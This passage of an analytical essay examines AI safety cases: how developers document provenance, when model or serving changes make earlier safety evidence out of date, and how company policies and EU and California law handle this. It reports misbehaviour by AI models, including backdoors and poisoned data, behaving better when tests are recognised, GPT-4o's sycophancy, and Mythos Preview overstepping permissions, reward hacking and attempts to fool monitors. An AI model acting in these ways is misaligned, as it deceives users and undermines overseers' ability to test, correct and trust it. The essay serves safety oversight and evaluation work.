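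An influential early framework for AI safety cases, by Clymer and colleagues, concentrates on the decision to deploy a finished model. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to influence earlier decisions too, such as changing pretraining to limit what a model can do with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They also object to having a separate safety case for each stage, because decisions in one stage affect the others.

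To show with 95 percent confidence that a model fails less than once in 10 million uses, testers would need about 30 million representative trials without a failure. They would need more if the failure depended on a trigger they didn't know, or if the model behaved better whenever it recognized a test. Records of where the data came from and who could alter it may therefore be the only practical evidence about a rare backdoor.

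The case for product evidence is also strong, because a careful process can produce a bad model, as OpenAI's did when the sycophantic GPT-4o update passed every stage of review. This supports Buhl and colleagues' rule that a safety case can't rest on process alone.

The comparison with aircraft also has a weakness. Engineers can calculate from a wing's design roughly how much load it will bear, so a record that the factory followed the design is good evidence of the wing's strength. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate a model's honesty from its training data. Until they do, a record that they followed a procedure is good evidence of safety only if somebody has measured the procedure's effects.

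One of Anthropic's arguments combines both types of evidence. Anthropic argues that its earlier models showed no sign of consistently pursuing dangerous goals despite heavy use, so a new model trained in a similar way probably doesn't have such goals either. The argument depends on records to establish that the training was similar. Anthropic gives it less weight for Mythos Preview than for earlier models because the jump in capability was larger. It also warns that poisoned data could make one model very different from its predecessors.

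Anthropic has also tried to measure how the training process affects the resulting model. Its researchers deliberately trained misaligned models and found that small changes to its normal training didn't readily produce misalignment that was subtle or consistent. But they used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable than Mythos Preview, so the result may not apply to newer models. Developers need more experiments like this if they want to rely heavily on evidence about the training process.

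In the meantime, the most defensible use of records is to help people interpret tests. A refusal rate of 99 percent is evidence about the model itself, and records can establish which model achieved it and whether that model had trained on the test questions. Both sides of the dispute should be able to accept this use, because it doesn't require believing that a good process guarantees a good model.

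### Whether paperwork breeds false confidence

A serious objection to this documentation is that it could make people less careful. A reviewer who receives 400 pages of hashes and signatures, usually from a team that wants to continue the run, may feel reassured without having learned anything about how the model behaves. Exact records make this worse, because a hash either matches or doesn't, while the most important questions about a model have vague answers.

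Feakins and colleagues take seriously the danger of "paper safety", in which safety cases become bureaucratic exercises in confirming what people already believe. The safety engineer Tim Kelly warned in 2008 about "safety case shelf-ware". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they harm people's judgment, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

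Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is largely a way of collecting evidence about risks, from the start of development. They think Greenblatt's criticism applies to documents written at the end of development to justify a release. They also reject the idea, which they attribute to Bowen and colleagues, that testing can stop once a developer has made one convincing argument. Engineers keep reassessing military equipment until it leaves service.

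Good records can also reduce confidence. When Anthropic disclosed that reward code had received Mythos Preview's reasoning, it gave critics a specific number to argue about and a good reason to trust the reasoning monitor less. Without a record of the graders' inputs, Anthropic could have kept believing that none of them included any reasoning.

This reply is convincing only if the developer looks for bad news in its records and acts on it. OpenAI's written dissents should help, particularly if the dissenters can inspect the underlying data and don't depend on the training team for promotion. A developer could also publish how many runs its safety cases had delayed, changed or stopped. If that number stayed at zero for several years, the reviewers would probably be approving documents without seriously questioning them.

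## When a change makes an earlier safety claim out of date

Safety test results describe the version tested, and developers rarely leave a system unchanged for long. Suppose a company tests a coding assistant in March. By June it has edited the system prompt twice, switched to lower-precision arithmetic, loosened a safety classifier and trained the model for a few more days. Repeating every test after every edit would cost too much, but if the company repeats none of them, it is relying on results from before all these changes.

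Under re-entry control, the Navy needs new evidence only for the parts of a submarine that a repair disturbed. To do the same, an AI developer has to know which of its earlier claims a change affects. Most company policies and laws specify when a developer must review its claims, but not which claims it should review.

### Compute, time and judgment

Until February 2026, Anthropic used numerical thresholds to decide when a model needed a new assessment. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, required a full assessment of dangerous capabilities when a model became "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. This meant either a fourfold rise in *effective compute* or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. A model that met neither threshold needed "no further testing", though the employee in charge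 of the policy could still order an assessment.

Effective compute is a measure of performance. It quadruples when a better algorithm makes a model do as well on the relevant tasks as its predecessor would have done with four times the training computation. Because Anthropic compared each model with the last fully assessed one, small gains accumulated. Three successive 1.5-fold gains multiply to 3.4, and a fourth brings the total to 5.1, which would have required an assessment.

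Anthropic measured fine-tuning in calendar time because it had no metric for the effects. A month of fine-tuning on dangerous chemistry could matter more than six months of work on a model's writing style, but only the latter would have triggered the rule. The rule was better suited to claims about what a model can't do than to claims about how it behaves, and was never meant to catch a change like GPT-4o's sudden flattery. Anthropic tested capabilities without the model's safety training and allowed a margin for later modifications, so the results could still hold after many changes to the safeguards.

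The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on a schedule and on judgment. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analyzed in public. For models used only inside the company, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those it has already covered.

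This is more flexible, but Anthropic decides what is significant. A public model that was no more capable than its predecessor but less honest wouldn't require the separate analysis, so a Risk Report covering it could be up to six months away. The drop in honesty would probably appear in the system card sooner.

The policy is stricter about safeguards. Once Anthropic has described a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep to that description or track noteworthy changes and report them, generally in a later Risk Report. This is close to status accounting, though the public might not learn of a change until months after it happened.

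OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". The framework's examples are further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, riskier uses or integrations, and a serious incident. OpenAI also records in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting the risks might no longer hold.

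This is the best of the company triggers because it depends on why people accepted the risk, not on the size of the change. But it works only if somebody notices that the justification has failed. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed. Loosening a classifier doesn't change the model's capabilities, so the six-month check could easily miss it. OpenAI says it "may" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, but doesn't commit to running them.

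Some developers have had no set timing for evaluating their models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' policies and found that nine specified when or how often to do so.

### What the law counts as a change

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations under EU law if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. The law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked 27* that compute is a stand-in for the underlying test, which is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly. For a model with systemic risk, a company that can't estimate the original compute uses one-third of 10²⁵ operations as the threshold.

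That is an enormous amount of fine-tuning. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations

The threshold is more than 500,000 times higher, but a run this small could remove much of a model's safety training. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 policy that fine-tuning probably makes safeguards easy to remove.

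The European Commission set the threshold high so that most companies that adapt a model would not have a provider's obligations. A company that crosses it has to document only its own changes and the new training data, which at least produces a change record. The threshold is a reasonable way to assign legal duties, but it is not a good way to judge whether old test results still apply.

It also doesn't apply to the original developer. In *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick notes that whatever the original developer does to a model after its large pretraining run belongs to the same model's lifecycle, "never a new model". The developer still has to keep its technical documentation up to date. If it signs the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), it also accepts that evaluation runs through the model's whole lifecycle and that it is important to keep assessing whether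 safeguards work. OpenAI's promise to update its reports is part of how it follows this code.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The developer has to judge what counts as substantial. Some old lines in Grok's prompt contributed to it calling itself "MechaHitler", but few people would consider a model substantially modified because its prompt had changed.

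### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes they expect to make, how they will test each one, and why the device will remain safe. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. For example, a plan for software that finds strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as accuracy on a fixed test stays above a limit.

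An AI developer could write a similar plan for its serving system. The plan might let engineers set a classifier's threshold anywhere between 0.4 and 0.5, or edit instructions about tone if the new prompt passes a named set of tests. Setting the limits early helps because nobody is yet under pressure to release a particular change.

The plan should compare every new version with the original baseline. If it instead allowed each version's refusal rate to fall one percentage point below the previous version's, ten changes could lower the rate from 99 percent to 89 percent.

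Approving changes in advance is harder for a general-purpose model than for a medical device. A stroke detector performs one task, so a fixed test can cover most of what matters, but a new prompt for a chatbot could affect its answers on almost any subject. Advance approval is therefore most useful for changes with narrow, measurable effects, and least useful for further training.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

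Cârlan and colleagues proposed *dynamic safety cases* for frontier AI in 2024, borrowing methods used for self-driving cars. A developer keeps the safety case in software that connects each claim to the evidence for it. When the evidence changes, the software identifies the parts of the argument that need revision.

In a simple system, every test result lists the configuration items it depended on, with their versions. Suppose a developer claims that its monitor catches sabotage, based on a test that used checkpoint 9 and version 3 of the monitor's prompt. When an engineer proposes version 4, the software marks the test result as out of date, followed by the claim about the monitor and any claim that relies on it, such as that agents can safely work overnight without supervision. The claims stay marked until someone repeats the test or explains in writing why the old result still applies.

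The safety case can also set limits on measurements from the live system, such as the number of successful jailbreaks per week. If jailbreaks exceed their limit, the software flags the claim about safeguards, which a new attack can make false even when no engineer has changed the configuration.

People have to write the links in a dynamic safety case, and a vague link can hide a gap in the evidence. Three days after publishing its risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its attempts to fool its training monitor had tested only one key component of the monitoring system. A link to "the monitoring system" would have made the untested components look tested.

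Dynamic safety cases also save less work when the weights change, because almost every test result depends on the weights. The proposal by Cârlan and colleagues doesn't address whether the original argument was correct.

### Five changes to one assistant

Suppose the coding assistant's developer has evidence for four claims: that the system blocks harmful requests, that the assistant doesn't take destructive actions while working, that a monitor detects sabotage, and that the underlying model can't give serious help with a biological weapon. Staff tested the last claim with the safeguards turned off. The re-tests below are based on how each part of the system works, not on an established standard.

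| Change | Claims it touches | Least re-testing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | Blocking, destructive actions, monitoring | The same test scenarios with the old and new prompts |
| Lower numerical precision | All results, especially those close to a limit | Paired tests on close results and long tasks |
| New RL environment | All four, plus claims about what the training left out | A check of the grader's inputs and the data, then every safety test on the new checkpoint |
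| Longer context | All four, for conversations longer than those already tested | Harmful requests, monitoring tests and difficult tasks at the new lengths |
| Looser classifier threshold | Blocking | The requests that the classifier now lets through, then new attacks |

Adding a prompt instruction to finish tasks without asking too many questions could make the assistant more reckless. The developer should test both versions of the prompt on the same scenarios and count only those where the outcome changes. Suppose that in 1,000 scenarios, 12 go from safe to unsafe and 3 go from unsafe to safe. If the edit had no effect, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3.5 percent of the time. If each prompt were tested on a different set of 1,000 scenarios, the same difference of 0.9 percentage points could easily be chance.

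The scenarios have to be broad. Anthropic tested its word limits for Claude Code for weeks and missed a problem that a wider set of tests later found. The claim about biological weapons probably still holds. If testers already used expert prompts to get the most out of the model, an edit about asking fewer questions is unlikely to get more out of it.

**Lowering numerical precision**, which means storing the weights with fewer digits, makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes its calculations. It rarely makes a model more capable, so the claim about biological weapons probably still holds after this change too. A claim with a comfortable margin is also fairly likely to hold, but a monitor that only just met its target could now miss it.

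Small losses in reliability can add up over a long task. If the chance of a destructive mistake rises from 0.1 percent to 0.2 percent per step, the chance of making at least one such mistake over 200 steps rises from 18 percent to 33 percent. A test of short questions would probably miss a change of that size.

When a developer increases a model's context length, the old safety results still apply to short conversations that use the same weights, servers and settings. Longer conversations give an attacker room for hundreds of invented examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests. They also let the model work with more material at once, which could make it more capable. Testers should place harmful requests at the beginning, middle and end of long conversations, and check that the classifier and monitor read all of the text. If the developer trained the model further to handle longer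 inputs, the model needs the same re-testing as it would after training in a new RL environment.

Loosening a classifier's threshold is the easiest change to re-test if the developer kept the classifier's scores. Suppose the classifier blocked 980 of 1,000 harmful test requests at the old threshold and would block 930 at the new one. Staff can calculate this from the saved scores, then give the model only the 50 requests that would newly get through. The model may not refuse these at its usual rate, because a request disguised well enough to get past the classifier may also get past the model. Staff also need to test some new attacks, since attackers will adapt. The claim about biological weapons is unaffected because its tests didn't use the classifier.

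If the developer makes several of these changes at once, it should also test them together. A prompt that makes the model more obedient and a looser classifier could each be acceptable alone but let too much through when combined.

### The environments added to Mythos Preview

Anthropic made a change of this kind when early internal use led it to add RL environments that discouraged Mythos Preview from overstepping its permissions. In some variants of these environments, the misbehavior had already happened when the model's turn began, and training taught the model to admit what had gone wrong and avoid making things worse.

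Anthropic's earlier judgment that employees could use the model was out of date before this training began. Anthropic later wrote that, when it made that decision, it was "not aware of the level of risk that the model posed". Monitoring during training had found loosely similar reward hacking, but Anthropic didn't know how that would carry over to real work. The model hadn't changed between the decision and the discovery of the risk, so a trigger based on compute wouldn't have prompted a review. OpenAI's test of whether the justification still holds would fit this case well.

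Training on the new environments also put the earlier test results in doubt, because it changed the weights. Anthropic argues that its evaluations stayed valid because staff kept the new environments separate from them. This is a good reason to keep using the same tests, but only rerunning them can show whether the old scores hold for the new checkpoint.

A more serious limitation is that the worst behavior had appeared when employees used the model for their work, not in the evaluations. A good score on an uncontaminated test is therefore weak evidence that the new training fixed the problem. Monitoring the later version on similar work would provide the best evidence. If the early version had done something destructive once in every 10,000 sessions, Anthropic would need about 30,000 comparable sessions without an incident to be 95 percent confident that the rate had fallen.

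The new environments could also have taught the model to do too little. They didn't reward finishing a task, so a model that barely acted could have scored well. The re-testing should therefore include ordinary tasks that require the model to act. Tests of whether the model admits its own mistakes also need careful review, because some of the new training taught it to do that. In its April risk update, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could still sometimes take concerning actions to get around obstacles, so the new training had not eliminated the problem.
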